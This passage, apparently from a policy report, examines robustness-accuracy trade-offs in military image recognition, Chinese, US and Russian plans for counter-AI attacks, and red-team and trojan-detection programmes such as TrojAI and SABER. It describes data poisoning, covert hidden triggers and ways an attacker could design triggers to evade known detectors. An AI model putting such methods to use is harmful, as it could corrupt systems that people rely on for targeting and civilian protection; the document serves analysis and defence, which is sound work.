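The training may also make a model easier for an analyst to check, which would link robustness to another safety property. When Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced each network's answer, the maps for robust networks looked more like the features a person would pick out. The researchers did not test whether this helped people catch more mistakes.

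### Choosing the balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's failures under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that are close enough to the dividing line between two labels for a permitted change to push them across. A model with 90 percent clean accuracy and 30 percent robust accuracy has a natural error of 10 percent and a boundary error of 60 percent, which add up to a robust error of 70 percent.

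Their training method, TRADES, penalises the two parts separately. For each picture x with label y, it tries to minimise

L(f(x), y) + β × max L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's answer for the original picture x, and x′ is any permitted alteration of x. The first term is large when the model mislabels the original picture. The second is large when an alteration changes the answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The designer chooses β, the weight on the second term. A very high β would favour a model that gives the same answer for every picture, which no alteration could change but which would make the model useless.

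| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 percent | 26.5 percent |
| 1 | 87.0 percent | 44.7 percent |
| 2 | 85.2 percent | 48.2 percent |
| 5 | 81.7 percent | 50.6 percent |

In these CIFAR-10 results, the trade-off worsens quickly as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, which improves overall accuracy if the enemy tampers with more than about 19 percent of inputs. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but adds only 6.0 points of robust accuracy, so overall accuracy improves only if the enemy tampers with more than about 47 percent. The right setting therefore depends on the enemy, and changing it means retraining the model.

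The second term does not use the label y, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled pictures. An army with thousands of hours of drone video has many of these.

### Whether real pictures overlap

In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the attacker can make one class look like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tests whether this is possible with real photographs. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, the researchers found the closest training picture with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. The closest pair differed by 56 levels out of 255, while the usual attacker can change each value by only 8.

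They then proved that such separation allows a perfect classifier. If pictures with different labels are always at least 2r apart, and the attacker can move a picture by less than r, then an attacked picture is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. A classifier that chooses the nearest class will therefore always label it correctly. But measuring the distance to a class requires knowing every picture that could belong to it, and a developer has only a sample.

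The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to train one. Yang and colleagues suspect that current methods fail because the networks learn their training pictures too closely. One TRADES network labelled 98.9 percent of its training pictures correctly, but only 84.5 percent of new ones. They tried dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. Gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and with plain adversarial training the robust score fell slightly.

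This is a good reply for cats and ships, which nobody designs to look alike. But if a wooden decoy launcher and a real one look identical to the sensor, no classifier can separate them. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that tidy test datasets may make robustness look easier to achieve than it is.

### What more data has achieved

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores robust models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It lists two versions of one large network from 2020. The version trained only on CIFAR-10 has 85.3 percent clean accuracy and 57.1 percent robust accuracy. The version trained with extra pictures has 91.1 percent clean accuracy and 65.9 percent robust accuracy. Developers have since used image generators to make many millions more training pictures.

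For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on artificial data of varying amount and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. Their best network reached 93.7 percent clean accuracy and 73.7 percent robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores 87.1 and 44.0 percent on the same leaderboard. Both kinds of accuracy have risen together, which would be impossible if every gain in robust accuracy required a fixed loss of clean accuracy.

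The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. People may do no better. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network. Their average score was 90.5 percent, assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly. In 727 of the altered pictures, the attack seemed to have changed or obscured the subject so much that the original label no longer fitted. Without those 727, the network scores 79.5 percent and people about 96.5 percent.

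Reaching human performance with existing methods would take roughly 10^30 calculations, more than even a rich government could afford. The calculations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024.

That network still leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. A modified version first scored 75.3 percent robust accuracy, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.1 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treats RobustBench as the reference benchmark, however. The table compares leading robust models with the best ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 consists of small pictures in 100 categories. On ImageNet, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 4 levels instead of 8.

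| Collection | Best ordinary model, clean | Leading robust model, clean | Leading robust model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 percent | 93.7 percent | 73.7 percent |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1 percent | 75.2 percent | 42.7 percent |
| ImageNet | 91.0 percent | 78.8 percent | 62.1 percent |

The ImageNet model's robust score may also be too high, because the model uses the same modification as the CIFAR-10 model that scored lower under a stronger attack.

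Some of the difference in clean accuracy arises because the best ordinary models use other designs and sometimes far more data. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the average gap fell from 17.9 to 8.5 points. The smaller figure may be too low, since the ordinary models used an older training recipe. A buyer would care more about the 17.9-point gap, because the best ordinary model is the alternative on sale.

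Developers without the extra data and computing power have gained much less. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a mid-size network with standard adversarial training reaches 87.6 percent accuracy on clean inputs and 48.2 percent under attack, little better than Mądry and colleagues achieved nine years earlier.

### Computing costs

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with ten attack moves per picture takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. At that rate, retraining that normally takes eight hours would take three days on the same machines. This is a serious handicap for an army that wants to retrain quickly in response to new tricks.

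Training with a single attack move takes much less compute but, as Mądry and colleagues found, may give no resistance to stronger attacks. High clean accuracy can hide this failure. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained this way against changes of up to 12 levels had 80.2 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy. Two other, more careful methods kept robust accuracy above 30 percent but had lower clean accuracy.

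The expense of training also makes the research less certain. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained each version of their networks only once because of the cost, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

Larger networks tend to be more robust, but a drone has to run the finished model on a small processor. The most robust version of one popular small network on RobustBench reaches 58.5 percent accuracy under attack, about 15 points below the record. Developers can partly make up for a network's small size by training it longer. Bartoldson and colleagues' network with 79 million adjustable weights scored 71.6 percent, compared with 70.7 percent for an earlier record holder with 267 million. They estimate that halving a network's size without losing performance takes only about 10 percent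 more training computation. A buyer of $300 guidance modules would also need to know the model's speed and power use on a drone's hardware, which these figures do not give.

Running two networks and combining their answers can also recover clean accuracy. One such pair on RobustBench reaches 69.7 percent robust accuracy and 95.2 percent clean accuracy, compared with 94.8 percent clean accuracy for the leaderboard's ordinary network. However, the onboard computer must be powerful enough to run both networks.

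### Other attacks and bad weather

All these robust scores apply to an attacker who may change every pixel slightly, and resistance to one kind of change extends only partly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models against attackers with different kinds of limits and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. A model near the top of the leaderboard may therefore be much weaker against an enemy who makes other kinds of changes.

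Even without an enemy, fog can change an image beyond the limits used in training. If it lightens a dark hull from brightness level 40 to 120, the change is ten times what the model trained against, and it affects the whole vehicle at once. Bunzel cautions that robust models may rank differently on degraded or unfamiliar pictures. An army that gives up clean accuracy for resistance to small pixel changes may not gain robustness to fog or new terrain, so it needs to test for those separately.

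### A law or a present limit

The tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable wherever an attacker can make one kind of object look like another, and more data does not help. For small changes to ordinary photographs, the tradeoff looks like a limit of present methods, because the classes are well separated and accuracy on unaltered and attacked images has risen together. That limit could still last a long time, given Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of what it would take to overcome. Military target recognition includes both situations. Better training might let a model resist small disturbances without losing accuracy, but a model that relies less on evidence a good decoy can imitate will still lose some.

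A commander usually has to choose a model without knowing how often the enemy will attack. If ordinary models get nothing right under attack, as on CIFAR-10, the benchmark figures imply that a robust model is more accurate overall once the enemy tampers with more than about 7 percent of inputs on CIFAR-10, 16 percent on ImageNet and 33 percent on CIFAR-100. A commander who wants only the best average result can compare these thresholds with the expected share of attacked inputs. If there is a one-in-five chance that the enemy will tamper with 60 percent of inputs, and otherwise it will tamper with none, the expected share is 12 percent. That favours the robust model on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary one on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

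The ordinary model does slightly better on average, but its worst case is much worse. In the ImageNet figures, it is right 91 percent of the time without an attack and 36 percent of the time under attack. The robust model is right 79 percent of the time without an attack and 69 percent under attack. A commander who could lose a campaign if accuracy fell to 36 percent has good reason to choose the robust model.

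Peacetime experience will tend to favour the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which mostly meet ordinary street signs, so a designer may be tempted to do without robustness. An army could keep both models and load the robust one when fighting starts, but it would have to switch before the first attack.

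## How do the United States, China and Russia plan to attack enemy AI?

How much robustness an army needs depends on how, and how often, its enemy will attack its AI. Counter-AI is military action meant to deceive, corrupt, overload or destroy an enemy's AI systems. Some of the thinking about it is public, but the evidence varies in strength. An article in an army newspaper does not commit anyone to act on it, an official doctrine does not show that troops have the equipment to follow it, and equipment on sale may have no military buyers.

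### China's three targets

China has not published a strategy for military AI, as Puranen and Kukkola (2025) note in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, a comparison of Chinese and Russian military writing. But its official thinking about war still covers enemy AI. The aim is to use missiles, cyberattacks, jamming or psychological pressure to paralyse an opponent, by striking critical points such as command posts and radars and disrupting the flow of information between them. Those critical points would include a targeting system like Maven.

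In May 2020 the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, carried a short Chinese-language commentary specifically on the risks of AI in war (PLA Daily, 2020). It describes breaking into and damaging a potential enemy's systems as normal in war, and adds that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when the data are poisoned. It also describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which countries keep taking steps that look very risky because no great power dares to fall behind. The commentary thus predicts that armed forces will field fragile AI systems even though enemies will exploit them.

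Five years later the newspaper published something closer to a plan, which Singer and Graham (2025) describe in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. Their source is probably an article of 20 May 2025 by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) lists it as "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare". "Intelligentized" is the usual translation of a PLA term for warfare in which AI has a central role. The scheme divides an AI system into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once. The last column of the table, which is not part of the Chinese scheme, lists defences that would probably help.

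| Target | Chinese methods | What would help the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk data and corrupted examples; coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat or even engine-vibration signature of another | Records of where data came from, training on varied disguises, several kinds of sensor |
| Algorithms | Inputs that exploit a model's weak spots; interference with its "reward" signals, so that it wastes time on fruitless searches | Adversarial training, limits on what the software may do alone |
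| Computing power | Physical strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and links; electromagnetic noise that ties up processors | Spare computers, protected links, software that can run without a network |

A reward signal scores how well a learning system is doing. Interfering with it could mislead software that keeps learning in the field, but a model that stopped learning before deployment may have no such signal to attack.

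A more robust model would help against many of the attacks on data and algorithms, but not against the physical destruction of a data centre. Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026, so such attacks already happen in war, whatever Iran's purpose was. An army that took the Chinese scheme seriously would therefore divide its money between better models and sturdier computers, and only the money spent on models would improve their judgement.

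### The Zhurihe exercise

The best-known Chinese demonstration took place on an unspecified date at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, according to Defense One. In Chinese exercises, the Red Force usually represents the PLA and the Blue Force its enemy. At night, Blue launched a heavy strike to destroy Red's artillery. The fire hit its targets, and smoke rose from the batteries that Blue believed it had destroyed. Blue then began to move its guns, as artillery normally does after firing, to avoid return fire. Exercise control stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

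The Red commander explained afterwards that he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had picked out these decoys, and Blue had revealed the positions of its own guns to Red by firing at them.

Russia's decoy drones used up Ukrainian ammunition and attention, but at Zhurihe Blue lost a weapon because it fired at a false target. Software that finds targets faster could make this problem worse, since a battery that fires at a decoy sooner also reveals itself sooner.

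The exercise provides only limited evidence about AI. The published account does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the officers who used it, and decoy guns fooled artillery observers long before classifiers existed. The PLA also chose the conditions and decided who had lost. The exercise does show that Chinese commanders practise this kind of deception against a force with AI-assisted targeting. Because both sides were Chinese, it also showed the PLA how its own targeting software could fail.

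### Teaching officers to overrule the machine

PLA writers have drawn that lesson too. In April 2025, according to Defense One, PLA Daily warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the data that trained it. It proposed adding deception to simulations and running war games in which people and machines work together, so that officers practise spotting and rejecting bad advice. Later commentary adds that instructors should be able to see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why.

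This is the kind of human check Danks proposed, with the useful addition of practice against deliberate deception. It will work only if the officers are good judges, and the PLA has doubts about that. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul write in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) that the PLA sees decision support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The PLA would be relying on officers to correct software that it bought partly because it distrusted their decisions. Morris and colleagues also describe articles from May 2025 in which the newspaper criticized some officers for relying too much on automated systems and others for still trusting intuition over data.

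### What the PLA asks companies to build

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then reviewed a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, communications, intelligence and targeting.

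Some requests fit the plan to attack an enemy's links and sensors. The PLA asked for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and for a library of algorithms for jamming. But many of the relevant requests concern the opposite problem, which is coping with an enemy's interference and deception:

- software to recognise people in camouflage;
- algorithms that remove background clutter and help missiles pick out their targets;
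- facial recognition that resists spoofing;
- a system to detect deepfakes (realistic AI-generated or altered images and video), with four detection models and three sets of test data;
- algorithms to counteract enemy jamming.

Probasco and colleagues describe no request for tools to poison an enemy's training data or to fool its models. This is weak evidence that the PLA does not want them. The study covers only public documents, and an army would probably keep such work secret. The requests also end five months before the newspaper published its three-part scheme. The researchers selected documents that involve AI, so their method would also miss most orders for inflatable guns or radar-absorbing paint.

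The purchases are better evidence for the fourth step of the argument, that armed forces will pay for robustness, because the PLA asked companies for software that can recognize disguised objects. But the requests do not show that the PLA got what it asked for. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished equipment.

Chinese companies already advertise much of what the newspaper articles recommend. Defense One lists camouflage that hides a vehicle from radar, infrared and ordinary cameras, full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and equipment that generates false target signals. One company, RealAI, sells software that automatically builds test cases to fool a customer's model. The customer can use it to find faults before an enemy does, but the same software could help prepare an attack, because attacks that work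 on one model often work on others. It is unclear how many of these products the PLA has bought.

### American policy and American proposals

American research programmes have concentrated on protecting the country's own models. DARPA's GARD programme studied resistance to adversarial inputs, and TrojAI, run by the intelligence agencies' research arm, looks for hidden triggers. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) presents itself as a guide to understanding and mitigating vulnerabilities, but its example of the red stars works equally well as a plan of attack.

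Some US officials were already considering attacks on enemy AI in 2019. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* reports that at a conference that year, Mike Kramer, of the Pentagon office for defeating improvised threats, described enemy autonomy as "an attack surface". He wanted to attack "the autonomy, not just the platform", for example by confusing a robot tank's software instead of waiting to shoot at the tank. Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency told the audience that a machine is easier to defeat than a human.

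At the same conference, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University used his university's diagram for building AI, which shows planning software resting on learned models, which in turn rest on data and computing power. Shaneman pointed out that damage to any layer can bring down the whole structure. The Chinese scheme of 2025 divides AI in much the same way. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, does too. Because both sides have similar ideas of where AI is weak, each can work out much of the other's plan by examining its own systems.

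Kunertova adds a fourth weak point, the people who use the systems, and considers it the most vulnerable. She also thinks the trend toward cheaper war is an obstacle to protection, because shielding makes a drone heavier and more expensive and shortens its flight time. An army that expects to lose most of its drones within days may respond to the threat of attacks on its AI by buying more drones rather than making them more robust.

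The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes Swarm Forge, a project to develop ways of fighting both with and against AI. The strategy is part of a wider push for rapid AI adoption, which Annett and Giordano (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The project's stated purpose is good evidence of intent, but it does not show which methods the project will develop or whether they will work. Combining attack and defence in one project might improve robustness, because people who learn to defeat an enemy's drones can try the same methods on American ones.

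The U.S. Army's new concept of operations makes deception a primary task for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*. The concept reflects official thinking, but it is weaker evidence of plans to attack enemy AI than Swarm Forge is. A drone that imitates a tank battalion on radar would deceive both a human analyst and an AI classifier, so the Army could want such drones even if its enemies had no AI.

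Individual writers go much further. An opinion article, C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for a doctrine of AI countermeasures with four parts:

- corrupting large language models;
- looking for flaws with the help of Conway's law, the observation that a system's design tends to mirror the organisation that built it;
- exploiting the biases of enemy leaders;
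- using radio-frequency weapons against the hardware that AI runs on.

The most developed legal proposal is in Aaron Conti's Lieber Institute article on covert data poisoning. Conti, an Army lawyer, wants the poisoning to begin before any war, under the law on covert action. That law requires the president to approve an operation formally and to notify Congress, but lets the government hide its role. He thinks recruiting an engineer inside the enemy's programme would be the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Other methods include adding many small distortions over time and planting a hidden trigger.

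Conti expects the enemy to lose trust in its AI even if it never finds the poison, and perhaps to return to slower human decisions. He concedes that the enemy might keep using the damaged system and that civilians could die as a result. He suggests designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. An army that cannot find the fault may stop using the system or keep using it as it is, and neither response makes the model more robust. The argument that having an enemy makes military AI safer assumes instead that an army harmed by brittle AI will fix it.

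Conti writes that China and Russia are developing defences against poisoning, including adversarial training and checks on their data, but he gives little evidence of particular programmes. His article expresses his own views, not American policy. If the government adopted the idea, the public would probably not hear of it, so the lack of a known programme is weak evidence that none exists.

### Russia

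There is little public evidence about Russian plans. Puranen and Kukkola examined Russian military journals from 2014 to 2024 and identified seven recurring assumptions about AI. None is specifically about deceiving an enemy's AI, but this does not show that Russia has no such plans. The study was about how Russian writers expect AI to change war, so it could easily have missed narrower work on fooling reconnaissance software.

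Several assumptions in Russian military writing point toward attacking enemy AI. Russian writers regard information superiority as decisive, and they include in it the ability to manipulate the opponent. Some Western scholars think Russia sees AI as an asymmetric way to counter richer rivals, using surprise and the opponent's weaknesses, and Puranen and Kukkola find the same idea implied in much of the Russian writing. Fooling an expensive targeting system with cheap objects would suit that approach. Russian forecasts also describe future combat robots as "resistant to manipulation", so the writers evidently expect attempts to manipulate them. They usually think such machines are 10 to 15 years away.

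Russian forces have put tyres on bombers and used thousands of decoy drones in the war with Ukraine, and these actions are better evidence than the journals. Puranen and Kukkola themselves caution that Russian military theory does not always match how the armed forces prepare for war, and someone who read only the journals might not have learned about the tyres.

### Intentions and preparations

The table sorts the main evidence by how official or practical it is and by whether it concerns AI in particular.

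| Evidence | Kind | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| China: attacks on data, algorithms and computing power | Commentary in the army's newspaper | Yes |
| China: decoys at Zhurihe | Exercise | Partly, since decoys also fool people |
| China: jamming and interference tools | Procurement requests | No |
| United States: Swarm Forge | Official strategy | Yes |
| United States: deception by drones | Army concept | Not necessarily |
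| United States: covert data poisoning | One officer's proposal | Yes |
| Russia: tyres on bombers | Wartime practice | Apparently |
| Russia: decoy drones | Wartime practice | No clear evidence |

The argument's first step, that an enemy gains from AI's failures, has good support. People in both the American and Chinese armed forces say openly that they want to exploit such failures. A commentary from NDU Press (2026), which publishes American military scholarship, describes the competition to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics" as under way and accelerating. China's purchases also give the United States more reason to exploit these failures. Probasco and colleagues found many Chinese requests for AI that tracks ships and submarines, and they recommend that Washington invest in deceiving it.

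The second step, that the enemy can cause the failures, has uneven support. There is clear evidence that the three countries are preparing decoys, disguises and jamming, but armies would need most of these even if AI did not exist. Their public writing about attacking the models themselves describes plans and proposals but no proven weapon.

A cautious defender would therefore prepare for decoys and jamming first, but would not wait for proof that an enemy can poison data before guarding against it, because a poisoned model may already be in service by the time the proof arrives.

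Singer and Graham worry that American forces will fall behind at deception. They want units that play the enemy in training to have their own AI reconnaissance and deception equipment, and every major exercise to mix real targets with fake ones. Defense One reports that a Chinese air force drone regiment was already training with such a mixture in August 2023.

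## How can AI be tested against an opponent who adapts?

An army can choose a robust system over a brittle one only if it can distinguish them in testing. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that looked for missiles in sensor data. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time.

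The 90 percent in the article's title is the program's confidence in its answers, not an earlier test score. This overconfidence made the failure more dangerous, because an analyst who checked only the low-confidence answers would probably have missed most of the mistakes.

Simpson blamed the training data. More pictures from above might well have helped, though pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle are hard to get. This was an ordinary test failure, because the conditions had changed but nobody had chosen the new ones to defeat the program.

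An adversarial failure happens when an enemy looks for conditions in which a system performs badly and creates them. Imagine a similar program that is right 95 percent of the time on oblique views and 25 percent of the time on views from above. If one picture in ten comes from above, its average accuracy is 88 percent. An enemy can reduce that to 25 percent, without decoys or paint, by parking launchers between tall buildings, where only an overhead sensor can see them.

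### Why random trials are not enough

If testers run 300 trials in situations drawn at random from those they expect in war, and the system never fails, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent. This is the same calculation as for the 21 pairs of patch photographs. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

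This reasoning holds only if situations come up in war about as often as they did in the test. Suppose the system always fails in one situation, which makes up 0.5 percent of the test conditions. Three hundred random trials have a 22 percent chance of missing it. An enemy who discovers it can recreate it around every target worth protecting, and the failure rate for those targets is then close to 100 percent.

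Testers can also look for failures deliberately. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends search-based testing, in which software searches simulated scenarios for ones that cause failures, such as a degraded satellite-navigation signal. This is much better than random trials at finding rare faults, but it does not measure how often the system fails. If 300 directed attempts find nothing, the 1 percent limit does not apply, because the attempts were not a random sample. An army needs random trials to estimate everyday reliability and directed attacks to learn what an enemy might do.

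The Pentagon would need fewer of both if it could predict how a model will behave in new conditions. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025), a paper for the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms, and that this puts both military effectiveness and compliance with the law of war at risk. Better prediction could therefore help both in combat and in protecting civilians, provided that someone uses it to predict mistakes about civilians in particular. But a prediction made for stated conditions would help less against an enemy, who can choose other conditions, than with failures like the Air Force program's.

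Even ordinary comparisons between models are scarce. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* finds that proper benchmarking studies, which score models on a shared dataset, are "few and far between" in national security. It proposes a set of defence benchmarks.

### How a red-team test works

A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to act as the opponent and find a system's failures. Suppose the system is a drone that searches for missile launchers with a camera and a radar, and an operator who approves each of its reports. Before the test, the army has to decide what the attackers know about the drone, what they can tamper with, and how much time, money and computing power they can use, because these limits determine what the result means.

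| | The attack succeeds | The attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows everything about the system | There is a fault, but a real enemy may not find it | Good evidence of robustness, up to the team's skill and budget |
| The team knows almost nothing | A real enemy could probably do the same | Weak evidence, since a better-informed enemy might succeed |

The team usually starts by testing the model alone, because testers can try thousands of altered pictures in a day. This is the cheapest way to find faults, and it puts an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, but it does not show that an attack will work outdoors.

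Next the team attacks the whole system in the field. The radar may expose a trick that fooled the camera, or the operator may notice that something is wrong. The system may also fail in ways that testing the model alone would not reveal. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has focused too much on the model, when an enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data and the links between them.

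Field tests should also measure how well people cope with the AI's errors. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for air strikes in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The time saved therefore depends on how quickly officers spot the bad plans, and an enemy who can add plausible errors slows them down.

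Field tests are expensive, so there are few of them, and a handful of failed attacks is weak evidence that other attacks would fail.

The developers then repair the faults. They can rerun the old attack to see whether the repair stopped it, and run an ordinary test to see whether the repair lowered clean accuracy. Neither test shows that the system has become harder to attack in general. Google's training of Gemini, for example, protected it much better against known attacks than against new ones.

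So the red team has to attack the repaired system again, with a fresh budget and full knowledge of the repair. The most useful result is how much effort a successful attack takes. If the first took two days to develop and the next took 40, the repair made attacks take this team about 20 times as long, and the army can compare that effort with what an enemy would gain. The team's effort is only an upper limit on what an enemy would need, however, because a cleverer enemy may find an easier attack.

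### TrojAI and hidden triggers

American research agencies have worked on several parts of this procedure. DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme develops methods for evaluating attacks on vision and autonomy software. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* treats GARD as evidence that people recognise the gap in testing, though the gap is still far from closed.

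IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to address hidden triggers in AI models. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but has a hidden trigger that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

The programme began work in 2020. Research teams wrote software to detect triggers in finished models, and the US standards institute NIST ran it on test data that the teams could not see, then published the scores. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, two main methods emerged:

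- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's adjustable weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when testers have similar models for comparison, but it becomes much less effective on large ones.
- Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that sets off the bad behaviour. In an image model, for example, software might look for a small patch that turns many different pictures into the same wrong answer. This takes much more computation, but was arguably the most successful method.

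Detectors that worked on images often failed on language. Removing a trigger without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and a repaired model may still contain part of the fault. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and there are far too many possible inputs to search.

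NIST warns that the published scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality. An enemy who has read the final report can also design a trigger with both methods in mind.

One finding supports the hope that defending AI against an enemy also makes it safer in other ways. Models can develop "natural Trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues found that some of their methods can help find and fix these too, so a search for sabotage could reveal faults that nobody planted. Fixing false shortcuts would improve recognition, but a model that recognises everything correctly can still recommend a reckless strike.

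### SABER and fielded systems

Through its SABER program, DARPA is trying to build a red team for whole battlefield systems. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors that the Pentagon had no adequate tools for such a team, no testing ground, no tactics and no guidelines for certifying its members. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the security risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown".

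DARPA's SABER program plans to have a red team attack an autonomous ground vehicle first and then a drone. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team can combine physical objects, attacks on the model, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days and the team works with four levels of access, ranging from white-box (full knowledge of the system) to hidden-box (apparently no access to the model).

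DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness with the formula

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to 1. A higher R means the team does more damage, or does it faster or more cheaply. The first experiment sets a baseline R, and the goal is for R to be 40 percent higher in the fourth.

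Suppose the weights are 0.5 for P and 0.25 each for T and C. An attack that halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5), with T = 0.8 and C = 0.6, gives R = 1/0.6, or 1.67. If the team later prepares an equally damaging attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises 41 percent to 1/0.425, or 2.35, which is enough to meet the goal without slowing the vehicle any further. Counting cost makes sense because an enemy is more likely to use a cheap attack.

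But SABER develops only the attacking half of the procedure, so success by this measure shows that the red team has improved, not that the vehicle is more robust. DARPA says that it will share feedback with the teams whose systems are attacked, but that the programme will not include hardening those systems or any back-and-forth between the two sides.

Average speed is also an odd measure of safety. A cautious vehicle slows down when its sensors disagree, which counts as a success for the attackers, while a vehicle that drives on regardless keeps its score. Bastian's slides list vehicle safety among the things an attack may affect, but the main measure for the ground exercise is speed. A developer trying to score well could make the vehicle less careful.

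SABER covers small models that classify and steer but excludes large language models, so it will reveal little about the agents and document summarizers that armed forces are now adopting.

No SABER results are public yet. The news from 2026 is about contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

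### What the rules require

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written to advise the Air Force, recommended linking red teams closely with ordinary testing. Red teams would discover attacks, and testers would then check systems against them. The committee considered testing every possible trigger intractable. It also cited the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic tests that include "potential adversary action".

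That directive leaves out much of the AI that armed forces use, such as software that summarises intelligence. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, finds that neither the Pentagon's manual for testing AI nor the security rules that Congress passed for 2026 make red-teaming a formal phase of model testing. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant writing for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, points out that a system could pass tests on unfamiliar inputs and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack.

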